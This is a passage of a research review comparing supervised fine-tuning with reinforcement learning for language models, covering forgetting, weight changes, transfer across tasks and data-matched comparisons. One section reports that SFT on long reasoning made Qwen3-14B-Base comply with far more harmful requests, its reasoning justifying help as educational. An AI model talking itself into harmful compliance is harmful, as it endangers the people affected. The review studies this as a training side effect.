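In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven question-answering datasets one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best value by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, SFT lowered the score from 47.5 to 30.6 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 48.3. SFT on all seven datasets at once still lowered the score to 33.2 per cent.

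Two details weaken the contrast. GRPO learned some tasks much less well than SFT, scoring 41.3 per cent on questions about medical images compared with SFT's 62.2, so it had less to forget. The result also varied among RL algorithms. ReMax, which compares each sampled answer with the model's most likely one, lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 35.4 per cent.

### On-policy answers or outcome rewards

Treating the model's own answers and the reward as separate ingredients gives four kinds of training:

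| | No outcome reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy answers | SFT on unchecked demonstrations | SFT on another model's checked answers |
| On-policy answers | On-policy distillation, self-distillation | GRPO, online rejection-sampling fine-tuning |

An outcome reward does not by itself prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues filtered their SFT data with the same reward function they used for RL, and SFT still caused far more forgetting than RL.

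A model can also retain old skills without learning from wrong answers. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that online rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which ignores wrong answers, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that lowers the probability of wrong answers from an external model, behaved like SFT. Lai and colleagues instead attribute the retention to the way RL skips prompts on which all rollouts earn the same reward. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, models trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method without GRPO's normalised advantage, also forgot little, although they often learned less.

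Forgetting is harder to explain in rejection-sampling fine-tuning on saved answers, because the method's ideal target is the base model restricted to correct answers, which is the perfect solution closest to the base model. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. The model probably learned the particular answers it saw instead of the distribution they came from, because it made two passes over at most five saved answers per prompt. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared. Preventing most of it therefore doesn't require the extra computation of generating new answers at every step.

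In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores every token of the model's own answers, so training needs no outcome reward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared it with RL from the same checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 55.0 per cent of a set of competition problems. RL raised this to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, and distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in about 1,800. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

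Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with ordinary conversations. This training lowered the model's instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation from the original model then raised it to 83 per cent, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36 to 41 per cent.

A model trained on its own samples to match a teacher can still move far from its starting point, because the training objective favours copying the teacher. How much the model retains depends on how close the teacher is to that starting point. Self-distillation keeps the teacher close by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy has a demonstration in its prompt, and the student copy learns to give similar answers without it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports higher accuracy on new tasks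 than SFT and much less forgetting. Each update takes more compute than an SFT update because the student first has to generate an answer.

The match between teacher and student matters in ordinary SFT too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from Qwen3-32B to train two models. Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher, forgot much less than Gemma-3-12B-IT.

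### Which weights change

RL also appears to change fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. RL left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6 to 15 per cent. The weights that RL changed were spread across nearly all layers, and the change to each weight matrix had almost full rank, unlike the low-rank changes that LoRA imposes. Training only the weights that a full RL run had changed gave a nearly identical model.

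The source of the data mattered more than the algorithm here as well. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses the SFT loss, left about 91 per cent of the weights unchanged in one model, compared with about 7 per cent for DPO on unfamiliar answers. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to the share of weights left unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve old abilities because it changes so few weights. The main objection is that rounding hides many of the changes. Most training runs store or use weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. A weight changes only if the update exceeds about 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.01, that is about $4\times10^{-5}$. A typical Adam step at an RL learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ is about 13 times smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight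 Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) that about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent keep the same bfloat16 value. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision instead, the model performed equally well and the updates were no longer sparse.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that the sparsity is partly an artefact but argue that the location of the changes is not. They replaced the fixed tolerance used in earlier measurements with one that scales with each weight. By this measure, RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged. Five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58 per cent of the weights changed by either of two runs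 were changed by both, compared with roughly 44 per cent expected by chance.

RL also tended to avoid the principal weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. SFT rotated the main directions of the matrices much more than RL did. To test whether the pretrained model's structure guides RL, Zhu and colleagues scrambled the weights of two layers without changing what the model computes. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence about where RL makes its changes, but it did not measure forgetting.

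Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained models on mathematics and measured a total change in the model of 6.5 after SFT, 2.36 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 0.78 after RL. They also merged the weights of pairs of models trained on different tasks. With one common merging method, the merged SFT models lost an average of 19 per cent of their original performance, and the merged RL models lost 7.1 per cent.

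### Learning rates, KL penalties and long runs

Many comparisons gave SFT a higher learning rate than RL, as *DeepSeekMath* did, and this could by itself explain why SFT moved the model further. Lai and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) makes this objection to much of the literature, because some studies used one fixed recipe and others chose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It cites work by Lin and colleagues in which smaller learning rates reduced forgetting and left performance on the new task about the same.

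Differences in learning rate are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *RL's Razor*, the two methods' learning rates overlapped, although none of the SFT runs on language models went below $10^{-5}$. When Chen and colleagues used a tenfold lower rate for SFT on a model's own saved answers, the model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes over the data. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) used the same learning rate and amount of data for both methods and found much larger weight changes after SFT. The Adam optimiser may contribute to this difference, because it takes smaller steps when successive gradients point in different directions, as they often do in RL.

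How much a model forgets also depends on how long SFT runs. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematical solutions. Its instruction-following score fell early in training but recovered to 68.9 per cent after eight passes, above the initial 64.2. A comparison that stopped after one pass would have recorded only the drop. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests weakened and did not recover.

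RL can forget less than supervised fine-tuning without an explicit KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used none, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments removing it made a clear difference only when Llama models learned instruction following. The penalty mattered more across Lai and colleagues' seven tasks. Removing it barely changed average accuracy, but training became unstable and needed several restarts. On a test of whether the model claims to see objects that are not in a picture, the model scored 74.2 per cent without the penalty and 88.5 per cent with it when it wrote out its reasoning.

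The pull towards the base model also weakens over a long run, because on-policy sampling keeps each update close to the current model, which may itself have moved a long way. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 1,000 steps with a divergence of $10^{-6}$ each can add up to a divergence of about 1 if they all point the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that 36 and 38 per cent of the weights were unchanged in two RL checkpoints from a programme that ran for more than 3,000 steps on varied subjects, compared with 46 to 54 per cent in three narrower runs from the same starting model. A distant goal has a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues moved the new task's bell curve further from the model's starting point, RL began to forget too.

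## Experiments on unfamiliar rules and unfamiliar subjects

The slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises is based on experiments with two tasks, a card game and a navigation task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts images and text, on one version of each task and tested it on another.

### A card game and a walk through city streets

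In the card game, the model receives four cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. Training uses compass commands such as "northeast", and the test uses relative commands such as "slightly left". The prompt always states the current rule.

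Both tasks have a text version and an image version, in which the model has to recognise the cards or landmarks. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues ran another test that kept the rules but changed the appearance. In the card task, they trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones. In the navigation task, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

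Both methods continued from the same SFT checkpoint. RL needed this start because the original model's output was so rambling that the program could not find an answer to reward. During RL, which used PPO, the program flagged wrong formulas and the model tried again, up to five times per hand. The tests counted a hand as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The comparison equalised training compute instead of examples. For a model with $N$ parameters, training takes about $6N$ operations per token and generation about $2N$. Chu and colleagues therefore estimated

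$$\text{SFT: } 6N \text{ per training token}, \qquad \text{RL: } 6N + 2N\lambda \text{ per training token}$$

where $\lambda$ accounts for the text processed while sampling. It was about 6 for cards and 5.1 for navigation, which makes an RL training token about three times as expensive as an SFT token. The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining expert answers. The results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Shared start | After RL | After SFT |
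|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New commands, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New commands, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The rows for new commands show the percentage of single moves that were correct. When the task used images and new commands, neither method completed more than 1 per cent of routes correctly.

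The direction is the same in every row, but the strength of the evidence varies. SFT's performance collapses on the new navigation commands, but its drop in the other cities, from 16.7 to 11.1 per cent, amounts to one route out of 18. RL's gain on the new card values is small and depends on the revisions. For the same compute, it was 0.48 points with one attempt per hand and 5.99 points with ten.

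RL also improved the model's recognition of the cards, while more SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues credit the outcome reward for the improvement, but that reward also deducted 1.5 points for misread cards. On the image version, none of the learning rates they tried took SFT clearly past 30 per cent, even under the training rule.

### What the model memorises

Suppose the hand is an ace, a three, a king and a six. Under the training rule the king counts as 10, so 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a correct answer. If the king counts as 13, the same formula gives 33, but (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24 is correct.

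The rule stated in the prompt never changes during training, so the model can fit the data equally well by looking up the king's value there or by treating every king as 10. A model that ignores the stated rule fails as soon as the rule changes, although it may still play the old game well.

The model may also memorise formulas for particular hands. There are only 1,820 combinations of four card ranks if suits and order are ignored, so a training set with many thousands of hands covers most of them. A good score under the old rule therefore does not prove that the model can search for a formula.

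### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested for the first shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the text card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on answers alone, both models solved more than 90 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands, but none when the prompt renamed the four moves.

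Lin and colleagues then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old rule. Llama's success returned to 90 per cent in Sokoban and 68 per cent in the card game, close to its scores on the original tasks. It could still solve the problems but ignored the changed instruction. In the card game, by contrast, Qwen scored only 1 per cent by the old rule but still had some success under new ones.

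The first remedy was to vary the instructions. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and explained them in the prompt, and the card game used several values for the face cards, none above 10. The second remedy was to train on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. For Llama, the success rates in per cent were:

| Training | Cards: training rule | Cards: faces count as 5 | Cards: faces count as 11, 12, 13 | Cards: five cards | Sokoban: usual moves | Sokoban: moves named by digits | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes |
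|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 | 91 | 91 | 12 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 | 99 | 43 | 24 |
| SFT, both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 | 99 | 95 | 30 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 | 43 | 28 | 2 |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves. They did little for the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where the score reached only 6 per cent, probably because this rule also introduces numbers above 10. A model that has learned to read the king's value from the prompt still has to find a formula for a set of numbers it has never seen. Worked reasoning raised the score to 86 per cent, presumably because the model learns from it to search for a formula.

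This also weakens the conclusion drawn from a control experiment in the original study. Chu and colleagues ran SFT on imperfect attempts that included errors and the program's feedback, saw the same decline, and concluded that memorisation was inherent in SFT. But those examples still used a single rule, so the shortcut still worked on them.

Lin and colleagues' comparison with RL is less conclusive. Their reasoning examples came from Qwen3-8B after they had trained it with RL on each task, so RL helped to produce the SFT data. They also chose checkpoints by average test scores, which included scores on unfamiliar rules. Llama trained with RL did poorly at Sokoban even with the usual moves. On five-card hands, RL scored higher than the best SFT recipe with Llama (37 against 23 per cent) but lower with Qwen (22 against 29 per cent).

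Worked reasoning does not help on every task. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) found that in Swiss legal translation, worked reasoning did not consistently improve on plain SFT, and RL gave the best translations. The models were tested only within the training domain.

### From mathematics to other subjects

A change of subject instead tests whether the model can apply what it learned from mathematics to programming, science or conversation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for the right final answer. SFT ran for one and a half passes over the data to match RL's 140 steps.

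They tested the models on four benchmarks in each of three groups. One SFT model learned from solutions with long reasoning and another from short solutions. The average scores in per cent were:

| Tests | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

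The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning tasks, but RL's four scores on those tasks average 51.0. SFT transferred to other reasoning tasks too, but unevenly, as its programming score fell. The large difference between RL and SFT is on non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

To compare models with different gains in mathematics, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

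$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on the mathematics tests}}$$

On non-reasoning tasks, the index was −41 for SFT with long reasoning and +29 for RL. The index is sensitive to low starting scores. Nearly nine tenths of RL's +29 comes from one conversation test, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2 per cent. A small gain in mathematics also makes the index larger in magnitude. It is −250 for SFT on short solutions, even though that model kept more of its non-reasoning ability than the one trained on long reasoning.

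Huan and colleagues also applied the index to models from other projects. On non-reasoning tasks, it was negative for all nine SFT models they list and positive for five of the six RL models. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned versions, while all six RL models started from base models, which had less instruction-following skill to lose. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same collection of problems. In that pair, the SFT model scored −57 and the RL model scored +39.

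Some of the lost ability may be a matter of style. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model filled its answer with words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". It also scored 2.3 per cent on a yes-or-no test of recognising false statements, where guessing should get about half right. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form.

### Training length, data and the base model

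Ren and colleagues challenge these results in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained the same base model on 20,480 long mathematical solutions, also from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, they too found large gains in mathematics and weak or negative transfer elsewhere. Over eight passes, programming and science shared the fall and recovery already seen in instruction following. The scores in per cent, averaged over three runs, were:

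| Test | Base model | After 20 updates | After one pass | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| Programming | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Instruction following | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Answer length helps explain the early drop. After 20 updates, answers to the science questions averaged about 23,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 before training and 9,000 at the end. The model had learned to match the length of the solutions before it could use the extra reasoning.

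The number of updates alone does not explain the recovery. With 640 updates in each run, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9 per cent, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8 per cent. But after 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics.

On the test of false statements, Ren and colleagues' model scored about 72 per cent after a single training pass, while Huan and colleagues' scored 2.3 per cent. Short training therefore cannot explain the lower score, and differences in prompting or answer format are more likely explanations.

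The quality of the solutions also mattered. Ren and colleagues compared short solutions written by people, some with missing steps, with short solutions from Qwen3-32B to the same problems. Training on the human solutions lowered the programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent and instruction following from 64.2 to 52.8. Training on the model-written solutions raised them to 40.3 and 71.7. The two sets differed in author as well as quality, and the model-written solutions came from the student's own model family. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL in models that accept images.

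Training on one subject improved performance on others. Long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent and also improved its programming and science results. Ren and colleagues attribute these gains to procedures such as backtracking and checking.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, doubt that SFT teaches such procedures. They argue that SFT teaches a model to write phrases like "let me recheck" but not to judge when an answer needs changing, and that RL improves this judgement. They cite experiments in which SFT models changed a wrong answer to a right one only 3 to 5 per cent of the time, however many corrections the training data contained. Ren and colleagues found more checking phrases in correct programming answers than in wrong ones,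 but counting phrases does not show whether the checks worked.

Weak base models gained much less from the same long solutions. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved on a broad knowledge test but got worse at programming, science and competition mathematics, even after eight passes. The much larger InternLM2.5-20B gained almost nothing in mathematics from the Countdown solutions, so size is not the only factor. Some larger models also recovered only partly. Granite-4.1-8B became much better at programming, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2 to 42.3 per cent.

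This training weakened refusals mainly because the solutions included long reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0 per cent of a set of harmful requests. This rose to 53.7 per cent after SFT on long solutions, but only to 23.3 per cent when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the final explanations. The trained model's reasoning often justified helping, for example on the grounds that the request was educational. Their comparison with RL did not include this test.

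That comparison trained models with SFT and GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. In competition mathematics, it scored 66.0 per cent and GRPO scored 19.7 per cent. The RL run was probably weak, because Huan and colleagues' RL model, trained from the same base, reached 55.7 per cent on the same exam. Ren and colleagues do not treat their result as a general ranking, because total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

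### What remains of the original results

Chu and colleagues' measurements still hold despite the challenges. Further SFT on bare answers with one fixed rule made the model worse at following a new rule, and Lin and colleagues reproduced this failure. RL from the same checkpoint did not have this effect, although its prompts also contained only one rule and the shortcut of treating every king as 10 would have received full reward. A plausible explanation is that the starting model already used the stated rule to some extent, and RL changed the model too little to remove this behaviour.

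The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim: RL is less likely than SFT to destroy a useful habit when the training data gives no reason to keep it. It does not support the claim that the SFT loss can only memorise. Huan and colleagues' result also stands for short training on another model's solutions, but not for SFT in general. The conditions that made a difference were:

| Condition | SFT transferred poorly | SFT transferred well |
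|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One fixed rule, with bare answers | Rules that changed between examples |
| Answers | Bare answers, when the test needed new arithmetic | Worked reasoning |
| Training length | One pass over long solutions, or 16 at a high constant rate | Eight passes at a decaying rate |
| Solutions | Short human solutions of mixed quality | Checked solutions from a larger model |
| Base model | Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters |
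| Skill tested | Refusing harmful requests | Programming and science |

The small Qwen3 model got worse at programming even though it trained on checked solutions for eight passes, so meeting one condition is not enough. These experiments also did not control for the source of the answers, because SFT trained models on answers from expert programs or other models, while RL trained them on their own samples.

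## Comparisons that give both methods the same data

Training SFT and RL on the same prompts does not give them the same data. Suppose each method passes once over 10,000 problems. SFT uses one finished solution per problem. GRPO with groups of eight samples 80,000 answers from the model, which improves during training. GRPO also skips problems that the model always or never solves, and it trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. If GRPO then generalises better, the cause could be the number of answers, where they came from, the choice of problems, the use of wrong answers or the training objective.

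### Matching the number of answers

Hou and colleagues varied the number and source of the SFT answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, and the GRPO run used eight answers per problem. RL raised the model's average on five mathematics tests from 42.7 to 50.9 and on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8.

The SFT answers came either from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, or from the model that the RL run had produced. With one correct answer per problem, SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on general reasoning. SFT averaged 34.9 with Qwen3-14B's answers, 38.7 with the RL-trained model's answers, and 40.1 with a mixture of 30 per cent Qwen3-14B answers and 70 per cent RL-trained model answers.

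More answers narrowed the gap. For each problem, the experimenters counted how many correct answers GRPO had sampled during training, and gave SFT the same number. With these 39,623 correct answers, SFT came close to RL. They then added 98,641 wrong answers to match GRPO's total of about 138,000, and SFT trained on the wrong answers exactly as if they were right. The averages on general reasoning were:

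| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

The mixture's 0.6-point lead over RL is too small to count as a win. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which reflects only the choice of test questions and not the variation between training runs. The mixture was also the best of several mixtures on these same tests. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture, half and half, scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL.

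SFT with three passes over the 39,623 correct answers took almost as much training compute as one pass over all 138,000 answers, but led to worse general reasoning. Repeating a random half, quarter or eighth of the answers also led to worse general reasoning, so the number of different answers mattered more than the amount of training.

The source of the answers mattered even more. SFT on 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B gained only 2.9 points over the base model. The SFT runs that matched RL trained mostly on answers from a model that had already been trained with RL. These runs show that SFT can reproduce the gains from RL when given such answers, but not that it could achieve them without RL.

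### When the answer format affects the score

Much of the gap between SFT and RL with one answer per problem comes from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should get about 10 per cent right. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 per cent. A score that low suggests that most of its answers were cut off or not in a form that the scoring program could read. Leaving out both tests changes the averages considerably:

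| Training (SFT with one answer per problem) | All twelve tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the other ten tests, the 70/30 mixture almost matches RL without any extra answers. RL's gain is also concentrated in a few tests, with about four fifths coming from MMLU-Pro, a planning test and a set of difficult language tasks. On several other tests, RL changes the score by less than a point.

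Hou and colleagues report scores on individual tests only for the runs with one answer per problem, so the effect of format on the larger runs is unknown, but it could be large. If the extra answers had raised SFT's scores only on the two MMLU-Pro tests, and only to RL's level, its average would have risen by 3.7 points. The actual rise was 5.0. Failing to answer in the expected format is a real fault in a model, but a different one from failing to reason.

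### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more answers per problem to the variety of methods in them. They had a language model label the methods used in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods, many of them rare. In the dataset with one answer per problem, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times, compared with 132 in the dataset with eight. Part of this increase comes from size alone, because a method that appears 20 times in the small dataset should appear about 160 times in one eight times as large.

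Models trained on more answers also used the rare methods more often in tests. To check whether the training data caused this, the experimenters removed solutions that used rare methods from it. On MMLU-Pro, the number of answers that used a rare method then fell from 550 to 455, and the number of correct answers among them fell from 108 to 40. The training data therefore affects which methods the model uses. The drop in correct answers is harder to interpret, because both tests in this experiment came from MMLU-Pro, where format can decide the score.

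A theorem about a one-layer transformer supports the account in a simplified setting. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each solution method, and the prompt contains a separate cue for each method along with filler words. The model already maps each cue to its answer, so it only has to learn to attend to the cues instead of the filler words. In the SFT data, one method is common and the others are rare.

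A single large gradient step is enough for both methods to answer the training questions almost perfectly. The test prompts then contain only one cue each. Let $p$ be the share of a question's SFT examples that use the tested method. For large $K$, the theorem gives

$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K}: \ \text{SFT's error is of order } K^{-3}, \qquad p \le \frac{1}{K}: \ \text{SFT's accuracy is at most } \tfrac12$$

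RL's error is of order $K^{-3}$ for every method. SFT raises the attention on a cue more when more examples use it, so a rare cue ends up with too little attention to outweigh the filler words. This does no harm in training, because the common cue is also present. RL rewards all correct answers equally, and the model starts with no preference among them, so the attention on every cue rises by about the same amount.

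The theorem depends on how evenly the data covers the methods, not on how much data there is, so ten times as many examples from the same source leave $p$ unchanged on average. The condition for success is also strict. With $K = 1{,}000$, a method needs about 14 per cent of the examples, so at most six methods can meet it. Unlike the model in the theorem, a real language model is more likely to use some methods than others before RL starts. The plain policy gradient then strengthens the correct answers that are already likely, as in the earlier example with two correct answers, so RL may treat methods less evenly than it does in the theorem.

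### A preregistered test with 100 prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so both methods learned from the model's own answers. Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses and the criterion for success before any training. The task is a counting puzzle that a program generates and checks. In a typical problem, the model has to find the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, square them, reverse their digits and give the median.

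Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a LoRA adapter, using three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 of the mixed set that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. Chaudhry calls the last set curated, because it contains only prompts likely to give GRPO a gradient. Each GRPO run sampled 19,200 answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model, also 19,200 for 100 prompts, and trained on the correct ones. Chaudhry tried nine settings of learning rate and training length for each rejection-sampling run but used a single recipe for GRPO.

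The base model solved 67.3 per cent of 300 new problems of the same kind. After training, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

On the curated prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.7 to 15.1. This comparison was preregistered, but GRPO had 19,200 rollouts against 14,016. The other two comparisons had equal rollouts and gave gaps of 8.4 and 9.2 points, though Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. Extra rollouts are therefore unlikely to explain the 10.9-point gap.

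Two control runs repeated GRPO on the mixed prompts with rewards that ignored correctness. Accuracy fell to 47.7 per cent with random rewards and was 63.7 per cent with a reward for any complete answer in the right format. The gain in the table therefore depends on rewarding correct answers. Format mattered more when the model sampled its answers instead of using greedy decoding. The format reward alone then raised accuracy from 42.5 to 60.3 per cent, above the 51 to 54 per cent reached by rejection-sampling fine-tuning but below the 70 to 77 per cent reached by GRPO with rewards for correct answers.

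Answers longer than 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. GRPO made answers longer, so this limit hurt it more. On the mixed prompts, the limit cut off 8.7 per cent of GRPO's test answers and 2.0 per cent of those after rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Even if all the cut-off answers from rejection sampling had been right and all those from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the three prompt sets.

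On a harder test with wider ranges and more steps, the length limit cut off 26 to 48 per cent of GRPO's answers on average, depending on the prompt set, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. In an exploratory rerun of this test with twice the limit, GRPO was 11.5 points ahead on the curated prompts, although some of its answers were still too long.

The main weakness of the comparison is that rejection-sampling fine-tuning hardly improved on the base model. Most of its training examples were easy. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. GRPO's gain came mostly from hard problems, where its accuracy rose from 29 to 58 per cent. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

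### Sampling again from the improved model

Chaudhry tested how much of the gap came from using old answers by running rejection-sampling fine-tuning in three rounds on the curated prompts. Each round sampled from the model the previous round produced. Accuracy rose from 66.9 to 70.1 per cent, which closes about 30 per cent of the gap to GRPO. That share is uncertain because the three-round version also trained on more answers, and running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

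GRPO refreshed its answers 300 times in the same experiment. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, gave rejection sampling fresh answers in every iteration as well, and most of the gap disappeared. They trained on problems from a collection of about 860,000 and measured the average score on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
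|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection sampling, fresh answers | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Same, with PPO's corrections | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Each iteration makes several updates on one batch of answers, so PPO's corrections reweight each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and apply the clip. With these corrections, training on correct answers alone improved the model faster than GRPO did for about the first 100 iterations. The model's answers then became less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO moved ahead.

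Fresh answers had also done better in *DeepSeekMath*'s earlier comparison. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO's objective reduces to a filtered form of SFT repeated on the model's own answers. This kind of SFT performed about as well as GRPO in the paper's experiments on GSM8K and Countdown when it was trained on both correct and wrong answers.

### Choosing the prompts

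GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gets no gradient when they all earn the same reward, so in effect it trains on only some of the prompts. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed prompts, the share of groups without a gradient rose from under 30 per cent at the start to over 60 per cent at the end. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* proposes that this selection explains RL's better generalisation, and tests the idea by applying a similar filter to SFT.

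The experiments used models that accept images. The model answered each training example eight times, and the example counted as easy if all the answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. Three SFT runs then used equal amounts of data, one with easy examples, one with medium and one with hard. After training on hard photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 7.1 points at naming objects in ordinary photographs but lost 14.1 points on drawings and other artistic versions. After training on medium photographs, it gained 7.3 points on ordinary photographs and 1.4 points on the artistic versions.

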